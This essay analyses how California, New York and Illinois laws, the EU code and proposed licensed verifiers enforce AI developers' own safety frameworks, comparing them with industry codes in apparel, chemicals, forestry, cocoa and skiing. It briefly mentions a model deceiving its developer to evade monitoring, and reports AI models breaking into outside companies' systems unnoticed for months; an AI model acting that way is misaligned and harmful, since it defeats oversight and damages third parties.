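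The framework must cover ten topics. Most of these, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, model-weight security and the use of outside assessors, are familiar from the voluntary frameworks. The list also includes risks from models the company uses only internally. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed the framework, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

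These requirements do not set a minimum level of safety. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for legislators. A company must describe its thresholds but can choose where to set them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed the following March brought the act into line with California's law.

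Two of the remaining differences could matter. A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York also gives an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules to carry out the act and to consider further reporting requirements. That office could plausibly define "in detail". California has no equivalent. Its legislature removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and did not add a general power to make rules about frameworks.

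### What happens after a breach

In both states, a company violates the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty depends on how serious the breach was. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that.

A company therefore no longer has the final say on what its promises mean. When OpenAI continued some training of Astra after promising to "halt further development" of a Critical model, it interpreted the promise itself. California's attorney general could in principle ask a court to interpret it instead. A judge might well agree with OpenAI, but OpenAI would have to justify its interpretation to someone outside the company.

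OpenAI made that promise in its Preparedness Framework, but it wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address its legal duties. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that both documents count. OpenAI could answer that only the document it published to comply with the law is enforceable. If courts accept that, companies could make only cautious promises in the legal document and publish their ambitious ones elsewhere.

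The fines are small for companies of this size. For the smallest company that either law covers, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue. If running a promised test would delay a release by a week and cost $20 million in sales, a company that worried only about a single fine would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught. Running the test would make financial sense only if a court case did the company far more harm in other ways, such as lost customers or damage to its reputation. The total fine could be larger, though, because SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a long breach might count as several.

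The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations nevertheless complained to the legislature that a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. SB 53 does not include a correction period.

The attorney general also has to find out about a breach. Akerman, a law firm, said that neither state yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. California can use companies' published reports, the confidential summaries of internal risks that companies normally send every three months, and whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a violation, including a breach of the framework. But the legislature removed contractors from this protection, so an outside tester or auditor who finds a breach has less reason to report it.

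Incident reports won't fill the gap, because the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers and stole some data would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

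In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished some tests three days late. A similar disclosure today could be evidence of a violation. The attorney general would be unwise to sue over a three-day delay, and the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to hide such lapses. Still, a lawyer would probably review the next disclosure more carefully before Anthropic published it.

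### Illinois adds an auditor

California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature later removed the audits in response to opposition and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law also left out the audits that earlier drafts had included.

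Both laws still require a framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A company could presumably comply by writing that it uses outside assessors when it considers them useful.

Illinois kept the audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its framework rules closely follow California's. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large.

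| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework duty starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| **Who writes the framework** | The company | The company | The company |
| **Maximum penalty for breaking it** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
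| **Compulsory outside audit** | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks. The state wrote some of the duties in that section, such as publishing the framework and justifying changes to it. The section's most important duty is to comply with the framework, so much of the audit will measure the company against its own rules. The auditor must describe any material departure, explain the reasons for it and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The act does not require an opinion on whether the company's thresholds are safe.

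The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking.

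These are real protections, and the text of the White House accord includes none of them. But the act lets a company keep the same auditor for twenty years and doesn't require a public body to approve the auditor first. It also doesn't explicitly ban the auditor from selling the company other services. The rule on financial interests might cover a large consulting contract, but a court would have to decide that.

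Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It chooses what to redact, but it needs a permitted reason, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and generally has to explain what kind of material it removed. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. However, the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. The attorney general could presumably also demand an unredacted report during a lawsuit, since the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

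Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move beyond transparency towards independent auditing. That is accurate about how compliance is checked, but the Illinois law leaves a company as free to choose its own rules as California's does.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The European Union combines voluntary and compulsory rules differently. Its binding AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

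The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a way to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and the AI Act still applies to it.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory writes its own framework and gives the AI Office access to it. Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also use it after making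 little effort to search.

European evaluators will therefore test the models, while Illinois auditors will mainly review whether companies followed their frameworks. The legal consequences of breaking a commitment also differ. In California, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. In Europe, the Commission enforces the AI Act, so a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to prove compliance with the act and may have to prove it another way. The European threat is probably stronger, partly because the fines are larger and the Commission can ask whether the company actually reduced the risk.

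### Three ways to harness private regulation

Governments have long used private rules and private inspectors. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) distinguishes three strong forms of this practice. A government can incorporate a private standard into public law. It can endorse self-regulation, in which private bodies set and carry out the standard. Or it can require third-party verification, in which private inspectors check compliance with public rules.

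California and New York have endorsed self-regulation and added a public penalty. They haven't incorporated a private standard in McAllister's sense, because each company's framework binds only that company. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI wrote a common limit on dangerous capabilities, a state could incorporate it by making it compulsory.

The European code also mainly endorses self-regulation, though public officials organised the drafting and companies must use their frameworks to meet duties that the law defines. Its outside evaluators add some third-party verification.

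Illinois falls between the second and third forms. As in third-party verification, private auditors check compliance with a public law, but this law mainly requires companies to follow their own rules. Illinois also lets the developer choose the auditor, whereas in the federal programmes that McAllister studied, the agency approves the third parties before relying on them.

McAllister reviewed eight such programmes at six American federal agencies, using official documents and twenty interviews with agency staff and other experts. Four programmes checked mandatory standards, for imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment. The other four checked voluntary standards, including those for the organic food label and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. In six of the eight, a company had to hire a third party to show compliance.

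She assessed the programmes on the reliability of the checking, rates of compliance, the effect on the agency's capacity, and acceptance by the public and industry. Where third parties were optional, she also considered how many companies used them. Her recommendations for a successful programme leave the agency with plenty to do. It should:

- match the strictness of the programme to the harm that a breach could cause;
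- build on existing standards for testing and certification where possible;
- make sure that it and the public have appropriate access to information;
- commit itself to overseeing the private inspectors.

This kind of evidence is better at showing how programmes run than at proving that they prevent harm, but it suggests some weaknesses in SB 315. The state agency has no duty to inspect the auditors and receives only redacted reports. The act covers risks that are catastrophic by definition, yet it requires less public control over the inspectors than the federal programmes for toys and organic food do. Illinois will also find it harder to build on existing standards, because frontier AI has few agreed limits that an auditor could test against, whereas toys have published safety standards.

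### Licensing the verifiers

Several proposals would give the government more control over who does the checking. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create "independent verification organisations" to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal institute that already tests models with developers' agreement, would license these organisations. A verifier that found a model breaking the rules or posing an imminent threat would notify the federal attorney general and those of participating states, who could go to court.

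Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this draft with proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published around the same time. Fathom is an advocacy group that has spent two years developing the idea of licensed verifiers, so it is not neutral, but the differences it identifies are useful.

| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
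| **Choice of verifier** | CAISI licenses verifiers | Licensing, with safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | Developers hire their own auditor |
| **What CAISI would set** | Safety outcomes | Safety outcomes | Audit methods |
| **Power over a dangerous model** | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop it | Government can block or deter its release | Government gives advice |

The middle row matters most for classifying the proposals. If CAISI set the safety outcomes, companies would no longer write the most important part of the standard. The arrangement would then belong at the bottom right of the table of nine combinations, which pairs an outside standard with an independent assessor. OpenAI's version would standardise the checking and leave the company more freedom to decide what counts as safe enough.

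By August 2026, a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, was also pending in Congress. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes a system in which licensed verifiers would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This would go well beyond the Illinois audit, because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still get a bad report. Virginia ordered a study of licensed verification in April, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

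Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, base their case on the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's models had broken into outside companies' systems, but Anthropic found out only months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered these events if the companies had kept quiet.

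They are right that the public had to rely on the companies' candour, but a verifier might not have been better at detecting the break-ins, since Anthropic had all its own records and missed them. A verifier with continuous access to the logs might have caught them, while one that visited once a year might have learned of them later than the public did. The value of a licence therefore depends a good deal on the access that comes with it. "Acceptable bounds" also still needs a definition that someone other than the developers has agreed to.

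### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

The obvious objection to fining companies for breaking their own rules is that it encourages them to write vaguer rules, as auditing does. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "at appropriate intervals". If both go five months without testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

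Legislators tried to limit this in two ways. The first is a list of compulsory topics, which prevents a company from leaving out a difficult subject. But California requires little depth on each topic. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 thanked its sponsor for amendments that changed the level of detail required in frameworks. New York requires a description "in detail," so its attorney general could more easily challenge a single sentence about thresholds, which might satisfy California.

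The second limit is that a company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. A rival, a journalist or an employee can now compare the two versions. However, neither state requires the justification to be good, and the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. The requirement also doesn't make a company explain why its framework was vague from the start.

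Anthropic made a related argument in its letter to the legislature supporting SB 53, warning that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. The law makes it risky for a company to do this secretly, but doing it openly remains legal if the company follows the procedure.

The small fines may weaken the objection as well as the law, because they give companies little reason to rewrite a safety policy. Companies may worry more about the embarrassment of an official finding, or about investors and customers who could use it in lawsuits. Those risks would still give companies a reason to choose vague wording.

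The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether legal enforcement leads companies to weaken their frameworks. In late February, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its broad promise to hold back dangerous models. The timing suggests the law may have played a part, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason. OpenAI had added its own exception for careless rivals in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the bill, so companies were evidently softening these promises before anyone could fine them for breaking one.

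Other parts of Anthropic's framework became firmer after the law applied. In April, Anthropic defined its threshold for AI research more precisely, and in July it promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in its Risk Reports. The July promise resembles SB 53's requirement that companies describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish under the law. The law may have prompted the promise, though Anthropic had other reasons to want outsiders to trust those reports.

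A few revisions by two companies are too little evidence to separate the effect of the law from the effect of competition. The scores that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 are a better starting point because they cover twelve companies and date from just before SB 53 took effect. Researchers could apply the same 65 criteria to the frameworks now in force and check whether precise commitments have survived. They would need to score the legal documents and the older voluntary policies separately, in case companies have moved their firmest promises to where the attorney general can't enforce them.

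## Have other industries moved from self-declaration to certification?

Some have. Clothing brands, American chemical makers and American timber companies all began with codes they enforced themselves and later accepted outside checks, though by different routes. The chemical makers' association never gave up control of its rules. The cocoa industry promised certification but missed its deadlines, and American ski resorts still rely on a pledge. Nobody seems to know how common the shift to certification is, because historians mostly write about schemes that lasted.

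| Industry | Own code or pledge | Outside checks | What changed | What happened to the older rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apparel** | Company codes from 1991 | Several rival schemes from the late 1990s | Standard-setter and assessor | Brands kept their codes and their own inspectors |
| **Chemicals (US)** | Responsible Care, 1988 | Optional reviews from 1994; compulsory certification agreed in 2002 | Assessor | Some codes continue inside the certified system |
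| **Forestry (US)** | Sustainable Forestry Initiative, 1994 | Optional audits from 1998, later compulsory | Assessor, then standard-setter | The code became the certified standard |
| **Cocoa** | Industry protocol, 2001 | Promised for 2005, then 2008 | Neither, by those dates | The industry redefined its promise |
| **Skiing (US)** | Sustainable Slopes, 2000 | One company, through a different standard | Neither | The pledge continues |

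### Apparel: outside schemes grew up beside company codes

When Levi Strauss introduced its code for suppliers in 1991, "our competitors laughed at us", one of its vice-presidents recalled in Reuters Events' *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer*. They expected the code to be expensive and to disqualify many of the company's suppliers. Nike had a code by 1992, and other brands followed. The brands used their own staff to check the factories. O'Rourke (2005), in *Locally Accountable Good Governance*, reported that The Gap had more than 100 compliance staff and that Nike had about 80 for its more than 950 factories.

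Several scandals came just before the change. In August 1995, Americans learned that more than 70 people were working in slavery behind barbed wire at a garment factory in El Monte, California. The next year, news broke of child labour in the supply chain of television star Kathie Lee Gifford's clothing brand. The Fair Labor Association's *Celebrating 25 Years of Fair Labor* traces the association's origin to these events and to reports about sportswear makers.

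On 2 August 1996 President Clinton brought companies, unions and human rights groups together at the White House. They formed the Apparel Industry Partnership and agreed to report back in six months, according to a timeline in *Apparel Industry Partnership's Agreement*. The partnership took eight months, announcing a joint workplace code and monitoring principles on 14 April 1997. Its members set up the Fair Labor Association in 1999.

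Both the standard-setter and the assessor had now changed. Companies and outside groups had negotiated the code together, and the association accredited external monitors to check factories against it and reviewed each company every year. Like a systems standard, its accreditation covers a company's programme for protecting workers, not individual garments. Reebok's footwear business was the first to earn this accreditation, in 2004, thirteen years after Levi Strauss wrote its code.

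Levi Strauss was not among the first companies to join the Apparel Industry Partnership. The Department of Justice's *Response to Apparel Industry Partnership's Request for Business Review Letter* lists it as having "indicated an interest in affiliating". Several of the partnership's original members had dropped out by then. The partnership told the department that its participants, apart from Nike and Reebok, had fairly small shares of the American clothing market.

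The company codes remained in use. Nike and Reebok kept inspecting their suppliers while they belonged to the association, and O'Rourke found that many companies still believed they could solve the labour problems in their supply chains on their own, perhaps with a consultant's help. Keeping their own inspectors alongside the outside check makes sense if brands want to hear about a problem before an outsider does.

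Other schemes appeared at about the same time. An American NGO created SA8000, a certifiable workplace standard, in 1997. The clothing manufacturers' trade association developed its own scheme, Worldwide Responsible Apparel Production (WRAP), in 1998 and began certifying factories in June 2000. Mayer and Gereffi's general history puts association codes before outside certification, but in apparel the manufacturers' association developed its scheme after the NGO had created SA8000.

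WRAP belongs in the middle-right cell of the table of nine combinations because the industry wrote the rules and accredited outside firms checked whether factories followed them. O'Rourke criticized the checks because factories paid the auditors directly and usually knew when they were coming. WRAP also did not disclose which factories it had certified. By April 2004 about 1,200 factories had paid to go through the process, while only 93 clothing and textile factories held an SA8000 certificate that March. These figures aren't strictly comparable because WRAP didn't say how many of its applicants had passed.

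In *Certified Globalization*, Bartley (2004) sees the same sequence in apparel and forestry: loose coalitions of companies and NGOs created the first certification programmes, and industry associations then imitated them, hoping their own standards would prevail. He also stresses how much governments contributed. The Clinton administration convened the apparel partnership, and its grants became a major source of funding for both the Fair Labor Association and the body that runs SA8000.

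### Chemicals: the same association with new inspectors

In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical producers' association conceived the Responsible Care programme that year and introduced it to its members in 1986. The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme on 31 October 1988 and made it mandatory for members. Debra Phillips, then managing director of the American programme, gave these dates in an article for the magazine Quality Digest.

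The American decision came almost four years after Bhopal, so the disaster was probably not the only cause. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Jennifer Nash calls Bhopal a defining event for the industry's image, but she also describes polls from the late 1980s in which much of the public thought the chemical industry had no self-control. Environmental laws that Congress passed before 1980 had also taken away much of managers' freedom.

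At first the members checked themselves. Each company compared its practices with six codes, on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention, and reported its progress. There was no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the figures knew how any one company was doing. The association then tightened the system in stages:

- **1994:** It offered optional reviews. A consultancy put together a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan was any good. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.
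- **1996:** The board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the codes into practice, and let one of its committees see the names of those falling behind.
- **1998:** Each company had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress.
- **2000:** The board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.
- **2002:** The board made certification by an outside auditor compulsory, both at headquarters and at individual plants.

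About half of the members had gone through the optional review by July 2000, and the figure eventually passed 60 per cent. So when audits became compulsory, after fourteen years of self-assessment, most members had already been questioned by outsiders.

In September 1999 two customers, Ford and General Motors, announced that their main suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. The association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford doubted the program's verification procedures and wanted an independent audit.

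Phillips gives several other reasons for the 2002 decision. In 1988, 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond what American law required, but new legal requirements had reduced that to 25 per cent by 2002. Performance had levelled off in some areas. Outsiders gave the programme little recognition, and some were calling for independent oversight. Phillips was describing her own programme, but these admissions are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

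The members argued fiercely about the certification requirement. Some feared that audits would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, or pointed out that management systems had not demonstrably improved performance anywhere else. The industry was also in a downturn, and no company was keen on another audit. According to Phillips, the American association would be the first of 52 national associations running Responsible Care to require outside certification of this kind. By about 2006, when she wrote, auditors had certified more than 50 headquarters and an estimated 100 plants.

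The American Chemistry Council still sets the standard for Responsible Care, although the assessor has changed. The association holds the copyright to its *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019). Companies can instead choose a version that adds 27 requirements to ISO 14001, so part of that standard comes from outside the association. The association also brought in accreditation bodies to oversee the auditors. Codes on product safety, process safety and security continue within the certified system, according to the certifier BSI's *Chemical Responsible Care*. In the table of nine combinations, Responsible Care has moved along the middle row.

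National associations also disagreed about who counts as independent. In Process Engineering's *Responsible Care Certification*, an interviewer asked the British chemical industry's association why it used professional auditors when the Americans and Canadians used teams of neighbours and industry colleagues. The association replied that the North American approach was good but not completely independent. Its own auditors all knew the industry and had to pass a test on Responsible Care.

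American chemical distributors, who buy from the manufacturers and sell to smaller customers, moved faster. Their association started its own code in 1991, and members at first assessed themselves. From October 1994 they had to send their environmental policies to an outside firm for review, and in May 1998 the association voted to require site audits. The distributors preferred a single audit to the separate inspections that manufacturers had been carrying out under Responsible Care, each in its own way. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 visits and told three companies they would need another visit.

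The distributors' association removed three companies in 1995 for refusing the postal check, and later removed nine more for refusing a site audit. Some chemical manufacturers also reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. These departures matter when judging a scheme's progress, because a scheme can become stricter by losing its reluctant members without persuading any of them. The American Chemistry Council went from 191 members in 2000 to a little over 120 when Phillips wrote. Mergers and the downturn may explain most of that decline, but the membership at the two dates still consists of different groups of companies.

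### Forestry: the independent scheme came first

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests, and campaigners and some businesses turned to the market instead. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) held its founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993, after four years of consultation. The FSC's *Our History* presents the organization as an alternative to timber boycotts, which could backfire by making forest land less valuable.

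The FSC had an outside standard and outside assessors from the start. It gave existing inspectors common rules and oversight instead of creating its own. An early report by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, says the council was already in talks with all four of the world's major forest certifiers about accrediting them. The FSC also received public money. According to Bartley, Austria restricted tropical timber imports, withdrew the law after a trade challenge, and gave the FSC roughly $1.2 million from that programme.

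The American industry's code came a year later. In the industry's own polls, about 55 per cent of people thought it did not practise sustainable forestry, and protection for the northern spotted owl had closed about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest to logging. In 1994 the industry's trade body, the American Forest & Paper Association, established the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and made it compulsory for members. Each company could choose which criteria to measure and could report on its own performance.

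Accounts of who wrote the original rules differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* (2011), a report for American legislators, says that industry representatives wrote them without outside participation. Sampson's *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, which is much more favorable to the program, credits foresters, conservationists and scientists as well. But Sampson describes the outside representatives as "observers and critics", which suggests the industry made the decisions.

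The programme changed how it checked companies before it changed how it made its rules. In 1998 companies could choose to hire independent auditors, and in the first year the audits covered some 283,000 hectares. Sampson expected the total to pass 34 million hectares by the end of 2002, about three-quarters of the land in the programme. In the meantime two foresters, one of them from the US Forest Service, carried out more than 50 field reviews to check whether companies' progress reports were accurate. These reviews ended once independent audits covered most of the land.

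Control of the standard then moved from the trade association to an independent board, after market research had shown that the SFI lacked credibility while the association ran it. The board took over the standard in 2000 or 2001 and separated legally from the association in January 2002. Its seats were divided equally among conservation groups, professional and academic experts, and industry. In 2007 a new organisation took charge of the whole programme, which the timber trade journal TTJ described as "now fully independent".

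The new standard started from the old code, so little of the code survived separately. Companies still wrote some of their own rules, however. Under the version that Sampson describes, each participant had to write its own policy on buying wood from other landowners, and American law left the details to the company. A first-party policy can therefore be part of a certified scheme, where the auditor checks that the policy exists and that the company follows it.

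The Congressional Research Service attributes the SFI's changes to market pressure to compete with the FSC. This is plausible, since an industry scheme that relied on self-reporting would have looked weak beside a rival with inspectors. Mayer and Gereffi also report that when Home Depot and Lowe's, the two largest American home improvement chains, recognised the FSC's standards, their major suppliers adopted them too. But competition with the FSC may not have been the only cause, because the SFI was also responding to bad polls, and outside audits were spreading in other industries in the same years.

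The industry's scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), has copied the FSC's system of inspection more closely than its rules. The SFI's *Comparing SFI and FSC Certification Standards* (2023) states that both schemes require audits by accredited certifiers and have boards that balance environmental, economic and social interests. The Congressional Research Service found the FSC's rules more prescriptive, with more requirements for what happens on the ground, and the SFI's more flexible. In 2011 the SFI had certified 58 million acres in the United States and the FSC 33 million.

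The FSC, the most independent type of scheme, existed before the association's code and then influenced that code to become more like it, so this history isn't a simple progression from company codes to association codes to certification. The American Tree Farm System, a programme for smaller landowners, is older than the FSC and dates from 1941.

### Cocoa and skiing: a missed promise and a lasting pledge

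In 2001, after reports of forced child labour on West African cocoa farms, the US House of Representatives passed a measure on labelling chocolate as free of child slave labour. The industry then negotiated a voluntary agreement, the Harkin-Engel Protocol, with legislators, labour groups and the International Labour Organization. The agreement was part of the reason nobody introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The companies that signed it committed to a certification process by 1 July 2005.

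A statement in the Congressional Record (2002) called the protocol "a breakthrough" with a finite timetable. It described the goal as being able to certify publicly and credibly, anywhere in the world, how farmers had produced the cocoa in a product. Officials and some company representatives at first thought the industry could do this in three to five years.

The industry missed the 2005 deadline. The companies got an extension to July 2008 on weaker terms and missed that too, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Cocoa Industry Fails to Deliver on July 1, 2008 Child Labor Commitments*. The forum is a campaign group and was hardly neutral, but the industry's own language had also changed. In 2001 the companies had agreed to a process that would ensure there was no abusive child labour. The industry's 2007 submission to Tulane University, *Certification for Cocoa Farming*,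 explained certification "as it has evolved over the past six years" and said it would support long-term change in labour practices and help eliminate the worst abuses.

Some companies went further than their industry. In 2012 Nestlé became the first food company to join the Fair Labor Association, where it worked towards accreditation for its cocoa and hazelnut buying. But that accreditation would cover only one company, while Congress had been told to expect an industry-wide certificate, and that promise had helped to remove the threat of a law.

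The trade association for American ski resorts founded Sustainable Slopes, an environmental charter, in 2000. Two public policy scholars, Peter deLeon and Jorge Rivera, soon found that it had no outside oversight, specific performance standards or sanctions, according to High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action*. The charter had 177 members at the time.

More than two decades later, this weak code has neither improved nor collapsed. The scheme is larger and still works by endorsement. NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*, the trade association's own page, says that over 200 ski areas have signed up and lists badges, grants and a pledge among the benefits and activities.

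Aspen Skiing Company did let an independent auditor examine its environmental management, and it kept its ISO 14001 certificate after the annual audit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *SkiCo puts some punch behind eco-friendly claims*. The article suggested that this might put pressure on larger rivals such as Vail Resorts. A company can evidently move to an outside standard even if its trade association does not, so the answer for the industry depends on whether one counts companies or schemes.

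### Three kinds of change

People often describe all of these histories as a progression from self-declaration to certification, but they contain three different kinds of change.

**A single scheme can move from self-declaration to certification.** Responsible Care is the clearest case. The same association kept running the programme but replaced self-assessment with outside audits. To show that a scheme has made this move, a researcher needs to compare its rules at two dates and, ideally, check that its members are still roughly the same companies.

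**New companies can join certification schemes while existing ones keep their own codes.** This is most of what happened in apparel. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 brands have their own codes in 1991, and by 2001 another 20 companies that never had a code have joined a new certification scheme. The share of companies with certification has risen from zero to 17 per cent, which is misleading because none of the original 100 has moved. Apparel is not a pure example, since some brands, including Nike and Reebok, did take on outside checks.

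**Rival schemes can converge.** The SFI came to resemble the FSC more in its audits and board than in its rules. O'Rourke found that many apparel codes were settling on the core standards of the International Labour Organization, although they still disagreed about wages and the right to organise. Schemes' rules can therefore become more alike while their checking stays different, or the other way round.

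The three patterns overlap, since the SFI both climbed and converged, but they lead to different expectations. If schemes tend to climb, a weak code is a useful beginning and critics should be patient with it. If new schemes appear above old ones, the weak code may never improve, and progress will come from whoever builds the alternative. If schemes converge, improvement depends more on there already being a demanding rival than on the good intentions of the people behind the code.

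AI developers could follow any of these paths. The auditors promised under the White House accord would take over assessment without changing the rules, as happened with Responsible Care after the 2002 decision. Unlike AI developers, however, the chemical companies already had a common set of rules. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI opens and the companies keep their own frameworks, the result will be closer to what happened in apparel. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the FSC in forestry, because existing certification under ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on dangerous capabilities.

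These dates also give some reason to be patient about AI, but little reason to be confident that it will move to certification. The forestry association took about four years to allow outside audits, the distributors took seven to require site audits, and the chemical manufacturers took fourteen to require certification. The oldest AI safety frameworks are from 2023, and three years of mostly first-party codes is not unusual by comparison. But those three schemes all did eventually change, and the ski resorts' scheme would have looked equally promising after three years.

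### How often does a code advance?

These histories can't be used to estimate how often self-declared codes become certified schemes, because nobody recorded all the codes at the start. Abandoned codes are also harder to find than successful schemes, because companies that build a successful scheme tend to keep archives, while a company that deletes its code from its website leaves little record of it.

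Someone who reads only about company codes that later gained outside certification might guess that this was normal. Suppose 20 codes gained it and historians have described them all. That would be half of all codes if companies had written 40, but only one in a hundred if they had written 2,000. The histories would be the same in either case.

Some failures are documented, but they are not a representative sample. The cocoa companies' failure is well documented because they agreed to a public deadline and members of Congress were watching it. A vaguer promise would have been harder to break, and its failure would have attracted less attention.

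Collections of case studies have the same limitation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, commissioned or gathered several dozen studies of standards in other fields to inform work on standards for AI. The public list ranges from nuclear safeguards to doping controls in boxing, and includes Responsible Care, the FSC and voluntary standards in American advertising. It is useful for learning how particular schemes work. But Karnofsky was looking for general context, and many entries concern government regulation. The list was also not a random sample, so a count of its successes would reflect which cases people found worth studying.

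No dataset has turned up that shows how often industries move from self-declaration to certification, although one may exist. The closest source is a 1999 survey used in Nash's chapter. It found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had codes of environmental management.

| Association's industry | Earliest code | Did it come to require outside checks? |
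|---|---|---|
| **Chemical manufacturing** | 1988 | Yes, agreed in 2002 |
| **Petroleum** | 1990 | Unknown |
| **Chemical distribution** | 1991 | Yes, site audits agreed in 1998 |
| **Textiles** | 1992 | Unknown; planning a verification programme when Nash wrote |
| **Chemical recycling** | 1993 | Unknown |
| **Forestry and paper** | 1994 | Yes, by 2011 |
| **Paint and coatings** | 1996 | Unknown |

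At least three of the seven codes later required outside checks, but 43 per cent is a poor estimate of the chance that an AI company's framework will do the same. The seven were association codes, so they were already past the stage where each company writes its own. The survey would also have missed any code that an association launched and abandoned before 1999. Two of the three codes that added checks were connected, because the distributors modelled their code on Responsible Care and adopted audits partly to satisfy its members.

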